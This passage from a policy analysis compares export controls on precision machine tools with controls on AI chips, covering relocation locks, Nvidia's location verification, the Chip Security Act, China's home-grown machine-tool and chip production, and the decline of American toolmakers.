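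A relocation lock could have stopped the six machines that CATIC sent to Nanchang from running there, if they had been new enough to have one. It would not have stopped Toshiba Machine, because the company was part of the deception and would have issued the unlock code. It also would not affect the machines that Russian factories bought lawfully before 2022, because those machines can stay where they are. Most of the machines that Russia now imports are Chinese, so any lock on them would depend on Chinese makers.

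An owner can get past the lock by lying about the machine's new address, an employee of the maker or dealer can hand out codes improperly, and a skilled engineer may be able to disable the sensor or replace the controller. Replacing the controller is expensive and may reduce the accuracy that made the machine worth smuggling. The lock therefore makes smuggling harder but does not rule it out, and it works best when the maker asks for proof of the machine's location before issuing a code.

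### Checking a chip's location by timing

A gyroscope would be of little use for AI chips, because manufacturers, server builders and data-centre operators routinely move them several times. Technical checks on where a chip is after its sale, known as location verification, usually rely on the speed of light instead.

A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

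maximum distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 800 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least about 38 milliseconds to reply. Its owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The chip signs its reply with a key to show that the reply didn't come from another computer near the server, so the method works only if the chip keeps that key secret.

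A slow reply proves little, because network congestion delays replies just as distance does. The checker therefore needs servers near the places where chips are supposed to be, and using several servers can narrow the area further. Tim Fist, a former engineer, told Reuters that the method would identify the country a chip is in, as TechSpot reported. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). By the formula above, 20 miles (32 kilometres) corresponds to about a third of a millisecond, so even small delays in network equipment make the location less precise.

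A location check accurate to twenty miles can tell Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from its neighbour. If a Chinese company with a licence for H200s passed some of them to another company in the same city, the check would not detect it. Like an on-site inspection, it would also not show who was using the chips.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, at first an optional service for data-centre operators, mainly for monitoring the health and inventory of their chips. It can also indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters at the time but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software uses data from the servers and communication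 delays to assess whether chips are in authorised places.

On 30 November 2026, the day before Jensen Huang began testifying to Congress, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that buy AI chips to rent them out) outside the United States. The tool's records feed audits by BIS, and Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to a company that declined.

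The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, a number comparable to the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had imported by late 2025. The software also depends on attestation, in which a chip signs a report about itself, and Voltgrid News writes that only Nvidia's Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips support this. The H100 and H200 chips in many of the American smuggling cases are older, but they may still be able to take part in a timing check. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary in favour of tracking, reports that researchers have demonstrated one on H100s.

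The new requirement also misses some of the routes that smugglers have used. The Texas businessman who pleaded guilty in 2025 and the Florida company in the Malaysian case bought their chips inside the United States, and neither was a foreign cloud company. A front company that buys servers only to resell them has no data centre to run the software in. Nvidia could catch such buyers if it recorded every serial number at sale and treated any chip whose software never reported back as missing.

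A chip keeps working when a report is missing. This is the main difference from a relocation detector, which disables a machine until its maker intervenes. A smuggled chip runs until an investigator notices its absence, finds it and persuades a court or a foreign government to act.

### The Chip Security Act

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who once designed chips, originally wanted something closer to Mazak's lock. In 2025 he planned for regulators to write rules on tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up, Reuters reported. The Chip Security Act, which he and seven other members of both parties introduced in the House in May 2025, focused on the chips' location. Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Senate version. The bill put off harsher measures, such as slowing a chip remotely, until officials had studied whether they were feasible, according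 to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that go abroad. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, notes in the critique *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the department could choose among several mechanisms. A timing check would qualify, but so would periodic audits at the buyer's site, so the bill could become law without requiring any chip to report its location. Rehman objects that predictable inspections give the owner time to hide things. That worry is reasonable, since prosecutors have alleged that smugglers filled a warehouse with dummy servers.

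The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the opposite. He described their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so this rests on Foster's word. But Nvidia's announcement later that month makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, at least on its newest chips and with the operator's cooperation. The checks are still untested against an owner who tries to falsify a chip's location. CSIS points out that the bill does not specify what happens if users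 send false location signals or break into the protected part of the chip that is supposed to confirm its location.

By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence act, along with the MATCH Act and a bill that would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, but they had not yet released the text. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline and becomes law this month, the Commerce Department will have until about the end of 2027 to impose a requirement, and a new generation of chips may be on sale by then.

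### Beijing's objections

Chinese officials began objecting before Nvidia had announced any tracking tool. In the summer of 2025, soon after the United States let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, China's cyber regulator summoned the company over "serious security issues". It said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology", according to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025).

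The accusation probably came partly from the debate in Washington. Foster had said publicly that much of the technology for tracking was already in the chips, and supporters of his bill had good reason to stress how easy tracking would be. A Chinese official could read these statements as evidence that the chips already had a tracking feature. Whether or not the regulator believed the accusation, it was useful to a government that wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

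Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and argued that hackers could exploit such features (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This is a stronger argument against remote shutdown than against location checks. An attacker who learned to forge a shutdown command could disable whole data centres, whereas a timing check only requires the chip to respond to a query. Software experts told Reuters that such a check was possible without compromising the chip's security, according to The Decoder.

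Mazak's design avoids most of this problem. The lock responds to a sensor inside the machine, and the owner types in the code by hand, so the maker cannot stop a machine that nobody has moved. A foreign buyer must still trust the maker to provide a code when asked, but has less reason to fear that the machine will stop during a political crisis. A chip with a similar design might need a new licence code only after failing a location check. That would still alarm a Chinese buyer, who could expect the American government to influence whether the code was issued.

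### Who installs the device, and who can refuse it

| | Relocation detector | Fleet Intelligence | Chip Security Act, March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who installs it | The toolmaker, at the factory | The cloud company, on its own servers | Depends on the mechanism that the Commerce Department chooses |
| Who bears the cost | The maker risks lost sales, and the owner waits for codes and may get a lower resale price | The software is free, but the cloud company does the work and gives up some privacy | Chipmakers and exporters first, and probably their customers |
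| What happens after an unauthorised move | The machine does not start | The chip keeps running, but its absence may show up in an audit | The law aims at detection, not shutdown |
| Who can refuse | Any buyer who is content with another make | Companies that can manage without Nvidia's chips | Foreign buyers who can manage without American chips |

Mazak was in a weak position to impose its device because customers who disliked the lock could buy comparable machines from other Japanese and German companies. The policy became easier to sustain as other Japanese makers adopted it. Vernyi suspected that some companies used similar devices without saying so, which suggests he thought the devices might put off buyers.

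Nvidia has much more power over its customers because demand for its chips exceeds supply. It now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates any chips, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, citing The Information. These lists show who is using the chips, which a location check cannot. Nvidia has also reportedly made its monitoring programme a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in South-East Asia (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). Because this information is commercially valuable to Nvidia, its customers have the same grounds for suspicion that machine-tool owners had when makers used the locks to repossess leased equipment.

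Some buyers will accept tracking if it helps them get chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a Malaysian hub, worried that the new American rules would vilify an entire region. But if a promise to use Fleet Intelligence helped his customers get approval for chips, he said, "by all means, we're going to do it" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). BIS could strengthen this incentive by giving faster licences to buyers who agree to location checks, much as the 2009 study recommended that it encourage locks on machine tools.

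Owners may also want tracking for their own purposes. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly tracks its AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). Alphabet has no reason to fear the system because it owns the chips and keeps the data, whereas a cloud company in Malaysia would be giving the data to its supplier and, through audits, to a foreign government.

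A legal requirement would spare Nvidia some of the commercial risk that Mazak took alone, since AMD and other American chipmakers would have to comply too. It would not bind Huawei, which makes AI chips in China and can offer Chinese buyers hardware that no American agency can track. Whether those buyers can do without the American product depends on how good the Chinese one is.

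## Home-grown production in the restricted country

A country that cannot buy a machine can try to build one, and the time this takes is one measure of how long an export control delays the country. The Soviet Union and China both tried to replace restricted machine tools with their own, and China is now trying to do the same with AI chips and the equipment used to make them.

### Soviet quantity without precision

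In the 1970s Soviet factories built roughly 200,000 metal-cutting machine tools a year, but only a few per cent had numerical control. Planners rewarded factories for output, which favoured long runs of simple models, and the Soviet electronics industry could not supply enough good controllers. Soviet buyers therefore imported what their own industry made badly, including Kongsberg's controllers.

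In 2009 Watts and colleagues found only one Russian company making five-axis machines, Sterlitamak, with four models. But Russian industry had collapsed in the 1990s, so the embargo cannot explain all of this weakness. China is a better test because its machine-tool industry grew quickly while the controls were in force.

### The forecast of 1996

When GAO investigated the CATIC sale in 1996, industry officials said that China could make simpler machines but could not yet mass-produce four- and five-axis ones to Western standards. Some expected China to need another 5 to 10 years to do so.

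American Machinist's *That Blur In The Rearview Mirror Is China*, a column by an opponent of the controls, describes a fact-finding trip to China in June 2006. The columnist found 13 Chinese companies selling five-axis machines and another 18 making numerical controllers, including eight with controllers for five-axis machines. Four years earlier, the columnist had found no Chinese manufacturer of this technology in operation.

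The early end of the forecast was therefore wrong, and the late end was roughly right if having machines on sale counts as success. The columnist, who wanted Washington to abandon its policy, thought most of the Chinese machines were about as accurate as Western ones but gave no measurements. The officials who made the 1996 forecast also came from an industry that disliked the controls, so they had some reason to predict that Chinese competition would come soon.

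### The foreign-availability test of 2009

Better evidence came three years later, when BIS formally tested whether its controls on five-axis machines still had any effect. Its foreign-availability test has four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Finding for five-axis mills in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The country makes the item, or can get it from a state that does not restrict it or whose controls do not work | 45 companies in China, Taiwan, Brazil, India and Russia made 183 models |
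| Non-US source | The item is not American, does not come directly from American technical data, and contains no more than a set share of American parts | BIS had issued no machine-tool licence to any of the 45 |
| Sufficient quantity | Supply covers the country's military needs, so American exports would add little to its military potential | Chinese and Taiwanese makers could supply their home markets and export |
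| Comparable quality | The item matches in function, technical approach, performance and service life | Accuracy figures overlapped with those of American machines |

China had 20 of the companies and 112 of the models, and Taiwan had 22 companies and 64 models. BIS concluded that China and Taiwan met all four conditions for certain mills and similar machines, but it did not have enough data to apply the test to five-axis grinders. This matters because grinders finish some of the most sensitive parts, including those for gyroscopes.

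The condition on quantity compares supply only with military needs, so a country can meet it while its civilian factories import most of their machines. China's arms industry was already buying from Chinese toolmakers. Jinan No. 2, a state-owned company, had sold five-axis machines, including some with a working length of 12 metres, to the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology and two other space institutes. Chinese military and aerospace companies reportedly used only Chinese machine tools, for security reasons.

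The finding on quality is weaker because it depends mostly on figures published by the makers. Only 23 of the 112 Chinese models had both an accuracy figure and a named standard. Standards differ enough that one machine in the study had an accuracy of 8 µm under the international standard and 4 µm under a Japanese one. For machines with straight axes under two metres, Chinese makers quoted 8 to 12 µm under the international standard and Taiwanese makers 8 to 10, while American machines ranged from 3 to 35. A good Chinese machine was therefore better than many American ones but clearly worse than the best.

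BIS allowed for this by limiting its finding to machines with an accuracy of 8 µm or worse, or 16 µm or worse if they had a longer axis. A factory that needed 3 µm accuracy still had to import its machines. Similarly, the limit Wassenaar members adopted in 2012 released from control most machines of the kind China could already make.

### How know-how got past the controls

Chinese toolmakers learned partly from foreign ones, through joint ventures, purchases of whole companies, and foreign factories in China. Watts and colleagues compiled a list of these relationships from company websites, brochures and trade shows:

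- Beijing No. 1 Machine Tool owned 49 per cent of a joint venture with Japan's Okuma and bought Waldrich Coburg, a German maker of large machines.
- Dalian Machine Tool had joint ventures with German, Japanese and British companies, and in 2005 bought 70 per cent of Germany's Zimmermann, a well-known maker of five-axis milling machines.
- Shenyang Machine Tool bought the German company Schiess.
- An aeronautical research institute in Beijing produced five-axis machines with France's Forest-Line, which had earlier sold such machines to the Soviet Union with Kongsberg controllers.
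- CATIC, which had sent American machines to the wrong factory in the 1990s, had a joint venture with the Swiss toolmaker StarragHeckert.

Ten foreign toolmakers, including Mazak and DMG, also had production in China. Their home countries' export laws could still stop them sending a drawing or a controlled machine there without a licence. But export laws have much less control over what a Chinese engineer learns by assembling machines for a Japanese employer for five years and then takes to a Chinese one. Governments also sometimes licensed the transfer of production data.

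The list shows opportunities to learn, but what the Chinese companies gained from them is harder to establish. According to a nationalist commentary on the Chinese portal Phoenix (2026), the purchase of Schiess was a disappointment because Germany ruled that the company's intellectual property could not leave the country. It also complains that foreign governments could take five or six years to approve a technology transfer, by which time the technology was out of date. If this is right, controls on know-how worked better in the German case than BIS feared. Both accounts come from sources with a motive, and the Phoenix commentary argues that China succeeded only when it stopped relying on foreigners.

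Chinese toolmakers could buy controllers, so they did not need to master making them. In 2009, makers of five-axis machines inside and outside China used the Siemens 840D more than any other controller, and BIS knew of no controller maker that restricted the re-export of Chinese machines containing its controllers. Several Chinese companies made five-axis controllers, but a toolmaker that wanted to win customers had good reason to choose Siemens.

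### Chinese machine tools in 2025 and 2026

China's government started a national programme for high-end numerically controlled machine tools in 2009. In 2019 it set up a fund of 147.2 billion yuan (about $21 billion) to modernise manufacturing, with machine tools among the priorities. According to an article in China's Economic Daily (2026), government support also includes tax relief, a separate investment fund for machine tools, and a commitment in the new five-year plan to use "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs. The industry ministry also brings toolmakers together with possible customers. Lu Qingliang, the chairman of Jinan No. 2, said toolmakers used to have few ways to reach users and few places to prove a new product at scale.

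The Phoenix commentary puts the Chinese-made share of five-axis machines in China at 6 per cent in 2015 and 59.5 per cent in 2025. An August commentary on Taiwan's yam News (2026) gives the same current figure. Neither specifies whether the share is by number or by value, which matters because imported machines cost more. The 2015 figure is also hard to reconcile with an older one. In 2007 a Chinese newspaper reported that imports made up only 10 per cent of high-end machine tools sold in China the year before, and BIS cited this as evidence of Chinese capability. Chinese manufacturers can't have gone from about 90 per cent of the market to 6 per cent in nine years, so the two figures must describe different groups of machines. The Chinese share has probably still risen since 2015, because Chinese five-axis machines now also sell abroad, including in Russia.

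The home-made share falls as the machine gets better:

| Grade or part | Position of Chinese makers in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Low- and middle-grade five-axis machines | They supply most of what China needs |
| Machines accurate to 3 µm | A few companies make them in small numbers, and China relies heavily on Japanese imports |
| High-end controllers | They have 30 to 38.7 per cent of the market, and Fanuc, Mitsubishi and Siemens dominate the rest |

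Chinese companies also claim to have caught up at the high end. People's Daily Online's *Gree chair says 0.003 millimeters is proof Chinese machine tools can stand* (2026) describes a machine from Gree, a maker of air conditioners, that finished a compressor part to within 3 µm using a Chinese controller and swivel head. That figure is the precision of one finished part, not the accuracy of an axis over its whole length. Gree has spent more than 6 billion yuan on its equipment business since 2015, but its chair, Dong Mingzhu, has said that its machines cannot fully replace the best Japanese ones, according to yam News.

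The Phoenix commentary goes further and credits the best Chinese machines with a repeatability of 0.4 µm. That would be less than half the 0.9 µm limit on the Wassenaar list, so a Japanese or German company would need a licence to export such a machine. The commentary names no model or test standard. It also admits that Chinese machines break down more often than German and Japanese ones and lose their accuracy sooner, as does the Economic Daily article. These admissions are more convincing than the claims, because both publications have reason to praise Chinese industry. A machine with these weaknesses can pass an accuracy test when new and still be a poor choice for a factory that has to hold the same tolerance for ten years.

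Foreign parts remain important to some Chinese toolmakers, including those whose machines Ukrainian intelligence reported in Russian arms plants. By contrast, Kede, a toolmaker in Dalian, reportedly makes more than 90 per cent of its machines' content in China, including the spindles, rotary tables and measuring scales that others import.

Chinese-language commentators and China's state press disagree about what Japan's August 2026 change to its export rules meant. The Phoenix commentary describes a cut-off, with case-by-case review of machines accurate to 3 µm or better and controls on parts, adjustment and maintenance. The Japanese edition of People's Daily (2026) describes a much milder change, a wider duty to report planned technology transfers in advance. Fear of a cut-off may affect Chinese buyers whichever account is correct. The commentators also complain about the relocation locks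 on Japanese machines, and Phoenix predicts that factory owners will buy Chinese machines rather than risk owning a Japanese one that nobody will unlock or repair.

### Controls, subsidies and market size

Export controls, subsidies and a huge home market all affected Chinese toolmakers in the same decades, so no single figure isolates the effect of the controls, but a few comparisons help narrow it down.

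Market size must explain much of the growth. China consumed half as many machine tools as the United States in 2000, the same amount by 2002 and twice as many by 2004, according to the American Machinist column. *Mapping Industrial Strength*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, puts Chinese production at $27.1 billion in 2022, about 32 per cent of the world total, against $5.9 billion for the United States. Most of those machines were of types not subject to export controls, so the industry would have become enormous with or without the controls. Official Chinese totals are larger still. The Economic Daily gives revenue above 1.6 trillion yuan for 2025, roughly eight times ITIF's 2022 production figure, so it must include much more than machine tools.

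The subsidies came too late to explain the first Chinese five-axis machines. BIS counted its 20 Chinese makers in the year the national programme began, and the columnist had found 13 of them three years before. If home makers really had only 6 per cent of the market six years later, the programme did not bring quick results either. The state could already help in other ways, since many of the toolmakers were or had been state-owned, but it had run no special programme of this size before.

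Taiwan gives a rough idea of how Chinese toolmakers might have done without an embargo. CoCom never targeted Taiwan, and its companies could work much more freely with Western and Japanese suppliers. Yet in 2009 Taiwanese makers offered five-axis machines with about the same accuracy as Chinese ones. This suggests that the controls had not set Chinese toolmakers back by many years at that level of precision. However, Taiwan had a far smaller home market to learn from, and the accuracy figures came largely from brochures.

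The low home share in 2015 also suggests that the controls were not the cause. Chinese factory owners could buy German, Japanese and Swiss five-axis machines, with a licence where one was needed, and they preferred them, so Chinese makers were losing to foreign competitors in their own market. The Phoenix commentary accuses foreign companies of charging high prices for machines that China could not make, then cutting those prices as soon as it could, which would leave a Chinese company unable to recover its research costs. A complete embargo would have removed that competition. Controls can therefore delay a rival by denying it know-how, but they can also speed it up if they keep foreign machines out, because its makers then have a protected market.

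The controls probably delayed China's production of ordinary five-axis machines until the early 2000s, though the length of the delay is uncertain. Chinese makers are still behind on the best machines and their controllers, 30 years after the forecast. The controls can explain only part of that gap, because precision is hard to achieve even for companies that face no controls, and Chinese makers have trouble with reliability on machines of every grade.

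### Huawei and SMIC

Huawei designs most Chinese AI chips, and SMIC manufactures them. Cambricon, a smaller designer, is Huawei's main domestic competitor. Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, joins two pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. Its TPP is roughly 12,000, about three-quarters of the H200's.

*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that Huawei shipped about 800,000 AI chips in 2025. Most of them contained dies that TSMC had made in Taiwan and that Huawei had stockpiled before American sanctions took effect. The figure is therefore a poor measure of what China could manufacture. For 2026, when the stockpile was running out, Huawei aimed for 1.6 million dies. If all of them went into two-die chips like the 910C, that would again make 800,000 chips, this time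 mostly from Chinese factories.

That is close to the number of American chips that the Commerce Department approved for China in the six months to May 2026, but Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that China produces only 1 to 2 per cent of the capacity of the American-led chip industry. They want tighter controls on lithography, so they have no obvious reason to understate Chinese output.

SMIC's total capacity is much greater, at about 1.12 million wafers a month at the end of September 2026, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A wafer is a silicon disc on which a factory prints many chips. SMIC counts in eight-inch wafers, so its capacity is equal to about 500,000 of the twelve-inch wafers that advanced factories use. Most of this capacity makes ordinary chips for cars, appliances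 and phones.

Huawei's domestic sales look more impressive than its output. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that the two companies were set to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers. Analysts in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to take nine-tenths of it. Chinese toolmakers have a much smaller share in five-axis machines, but that share is better evidence of quality because Chinese factories can still choose a Japanese or German machine. Buyers of AI chips in China have much less choice, since Nvidia has stopped selling them there.

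Chinese chips are also more competitive for some tasks than others. Chen Jing, an analyst quoted in Global Times, thinks Huawei's and Cambricon's processors can already handle many inference tasks, which involve running models that are already trained. Xiang Ligang, another analyst quoted there, expects the gap between the best Chinese and American models to last for some time, partly because large training clusters cost so much. Huawei plans to release a new chip every year until 2029. The next, the Ascend 960DT, should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026).

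### Advanced chips from older lithography machines

SMIC makes its best chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead of ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. DUV machines print with light that has a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm), compared with 13.5 nm for EUV. SMIC uses the immersion version, which puts a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines.

One exposure on such a machine is too coarse for a modern AI chip, so SMIC prints the finest layers in two, three or four passes, each adding part of the pattern. The industry calls this multi-patterning. Every extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, which ruins some of the chips. Fedasiuk and Torres report that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's and that as few as 20 per cent of its chips may work. (Names like "5 nm" now label generations of manufacturing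 and no longer measure any part of the chip.)

SMIC sold its first 7 nm chips in 2022, four years after TSMC began producing them. The gap has widened since. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) estimates that China's most advanced volume production was still at 7 nm in June 2026, when TSMC was making chips at 2 nm.

A rough calculation shows that the number of lithography machines does not limit Huawei's present plans. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024 alone, each able to make at most 2.4 million passes a year, or 216 million together. A 7 nm chip takes about 80 lithography steps, and they estimate that multi-patterning increases the machine time per wafer by half to double. On the pessimistic assumption that immersion machines do all the steps, each wafer would need:

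80 × 1.5 = 120 passes, to 80 × 2 = 160 passes

The 90 machines could then print between 1.35 million and 1.8 million wafers a year. A twelve-inch wafer has room for 60 to 80 large AI dies. If only 20 per cent of them worked, Huawei would need between 100,000 and 133,000 wafers for its 1.6 million dies, less than a tenth of that capacity. Maintenance and other chips take up some of the capacity, but the margin is wide. Poor yields, the other equipment in the factory and the supply of memory are more likely to hold Huawei back.

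### Memory and the rest of the factory

Huawei's processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor, and China has not replaced the South Korean suppliers. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that the country's two large memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, had a record year in 2026, but that no Chinese company made HBM in volume. Huawei ships HBM under its own name but does not identify who makes it. CXMT started mass production of its fifth generation of ordinary memory in September, including a type of chip used in phones and laptops.

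Rising prices are another sign of this shortage. Chinese makers raised the prices of their new AI chips by up to 50 per cent within two months in 2026, as memory from the world's leading suppliers became more expensive, according to the Russian technology site CNews (2026). Strong demand may explain part of the increase, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry no longer depends on foreign supply.

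China has made more progress with the other machines in a chip factory. Chinese toolmakers supplied about 35 per cent of the equipment that factories in China installed in 2025, up from about 25 per cent a year earlier (Wang, 2026, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*). They are strongest in etching and deposition, and NAURA is one of the main suppliers.

### Chinese lithography machines

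In the summer of 2026 a Shanghai company, Aishengna, delivered its first five immersion DUV machines, and chip factories began testing them at 28 nm (DIGITIMES, *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation*, 2026). *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes the start of production as a move towards limited commercial use. The planned output is small, at five Chinese machines a year compared with ASML's 130 (James, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026).

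Chinese EUV machines are much further off. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a prototype 15-watt light source. According to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li 2026), the company says that 90 per cent of the source's parts are Chinese and expects commercial use in three to five years. The sources in ASML's first machines for volume production gave about 250 watts. A weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer, and at 6 per cent of the power a factory would print far too few chips to pay for the machine. The source is also only one of more than 100,000 parts in an EUV machine. A complete Chinese EUV prototype exists, but by August 2026 it had made no chips.

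Korean specialists were sceptical, according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suggested that China may publicise such prototypes to persuade the United States and its allies that the restrictions are pointless. He recalled that China had announced an earlier lithography machine that, as far as he knew, never entered mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed to the need for state-backed projects to show results. Both may be biased, since South Korea's chip industry competes with China's, but the low power of the light source supports their view.

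Low and colleagues used ASML's history to estimate when China will have its own advanced lithography machines. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers began commercial production with them in 2019. If the Chinese EUV prototype is at about the stage ASML had reached in 2006, the same 13 years would lead to 2039. Their forecast is the late 2030s for EUV and the mid-2030s for immersion DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips on a large commercial scale. The delivery of five Chinese machines a month after they published does not change this forecast, because factories are still testing those machines at 28 nm.

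One company's history is a weak basis for a forecast, as Low and colleagues recognise. Chinese engineers have generous state support and know that EUV works and roughly how ASML did it, while ASML had to find out whether the idea was practical. But ASML could draw on some 5,100 suppliers around the world, and China has to reproduce many of their specialities at home. Among other estimates, ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind, and Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully home-made DUV machines and early EUV ones by 2030. A "pre-commercial" EUV machine of the kind Patel predicts could be compatible with the later dates, since ASML spent 13 years at that stage.

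### The parts that stayed hardest to copy

| | Machine tools | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| What China now makes in quantity | Ordinary and middle-grade five-axis machines | Processor designs, etching and deposition equipment, ordinary memory |
| What it still struggles to make | High-end controllers, precision spindles and bearings | EUV lithography, immersion lithography in volume, high-bandwidth memory |
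| How its companies manage meanwhile | They buy controllers from Fanuc, Mitsubishi and Siemens | They use older ASML machines, stockpiles, and memory of undisclosed origin |
| Cost of managing this way | Dependence on a foreign supplier | The same dependence, with higher costs and lower yields |

The difficult parts on both lists improve mainly through use. A controller's maker needs years of data from real cutting jobs to correct for heat, vibration and wear. Chinese controllers got few demanding jobs while Japanese machines were doing them, and machinists trained on Fanuc controllers saw little reason to risk an expensive workpiece on an unfamiliar one. In lithography, Low and colleagues emphasise that a toolmaker similarly needs long cooperation with the chipmakers who use its machines, so it matters that Chinese factories are now testing Aishengna's machines.

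The controls let Chinese toolmakers buy good foreign controllers, so they could sell competitive machines without learning to make their own. After two decades, foreign companies still hold more than 60 per cent of the high-end market. Nobody will sell China an EUV machine, so SMIC and Huawei have a much stronger reason to finish a Chinese one than the toolmakers had to replace Siemens controllers. But unlike the toolmakers, they have no imported version to use and study while they develop their own.

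## Commercial pressure and the cost to exporters

When export controls shield a restricted country's own manufacturers from foreign competition, they also take customers away from the foreign companies that used to supply that country. Those companies ask their governments for relief, and they often get it. Opponents of the chip controls often cite the American machine-tool industry as an example of this harm, saying that export controls ruined it.

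### Did export controls ruin American toolmakers?

In CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, James Lewis, who helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, wrote that the United States put very tight controls on its toolmakers after the Toshiba affair and that "most were driven out of business". (He is not the nonproliferation specialist who wrote about Horkos.) He repeated the claim in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, and predicted that chip controls would likewise strengthen China's chip industry. Neither article gives figures for machine tools.

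The timing is strong evidence against his argument. American toolmakers' shipments fell from a peak of about $5.1 billion in 1981 to about $2.1 billion in 1983. Japan overtook the United States as the largest producer in 1982, and imports rose from roughly a quarter of American purchases at the start of the decade to about half in 1986. American officials first heard about the Leningrad machines that year, so any tightening that followed hit an industry that had already lost much of its home market. CoCom then shortened its control lists in 1990 and 1991.

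A recession cut American toolmakers' orders in the early 1980s, and a strong dollar made foreign machines cheaper. Customers had also come to prefer Japanese machines, which were smaller and simpler than those American companies built to order for aircraft and car plants, and had a better reputation for reliability. They were also available sooner. In the boom of the late 1970s, American makers let orders pile up until buyers waited a year or more, while Japanese companies kept standard computer-controlled lathes and machining centres in stock. Max Holland's *When the Machine Stopped* (1989) describes the decline of one American maker, Burgmaster of Los Angeles. Quality suffered after the conglomerate Houdaille bought the company in 1965, and a debt-financed buyout in 1979 left little money for new designs. Houdaille asked Washington to act against Japanese competitors in 1982 and closed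 Burgmaster in 1985.

The industry itself blamed imports at the time. In 1983 its trade association asked for limits on foreign machines, arguing that the country needed its own toolmakers for defence. In 1986 the Reagan administration persuaded Japan and Taiwan to restrict their shipments of several types for five years, and it later extended some of the limits to the end of 1993. The agreements gave American companies temporary relief, but Japanese companies could avoid them by building machines in the United States. Okuma opened in North Carolina in 1987, the first year of the limits, and Mazak had been making machines in Kentucky since 1974.

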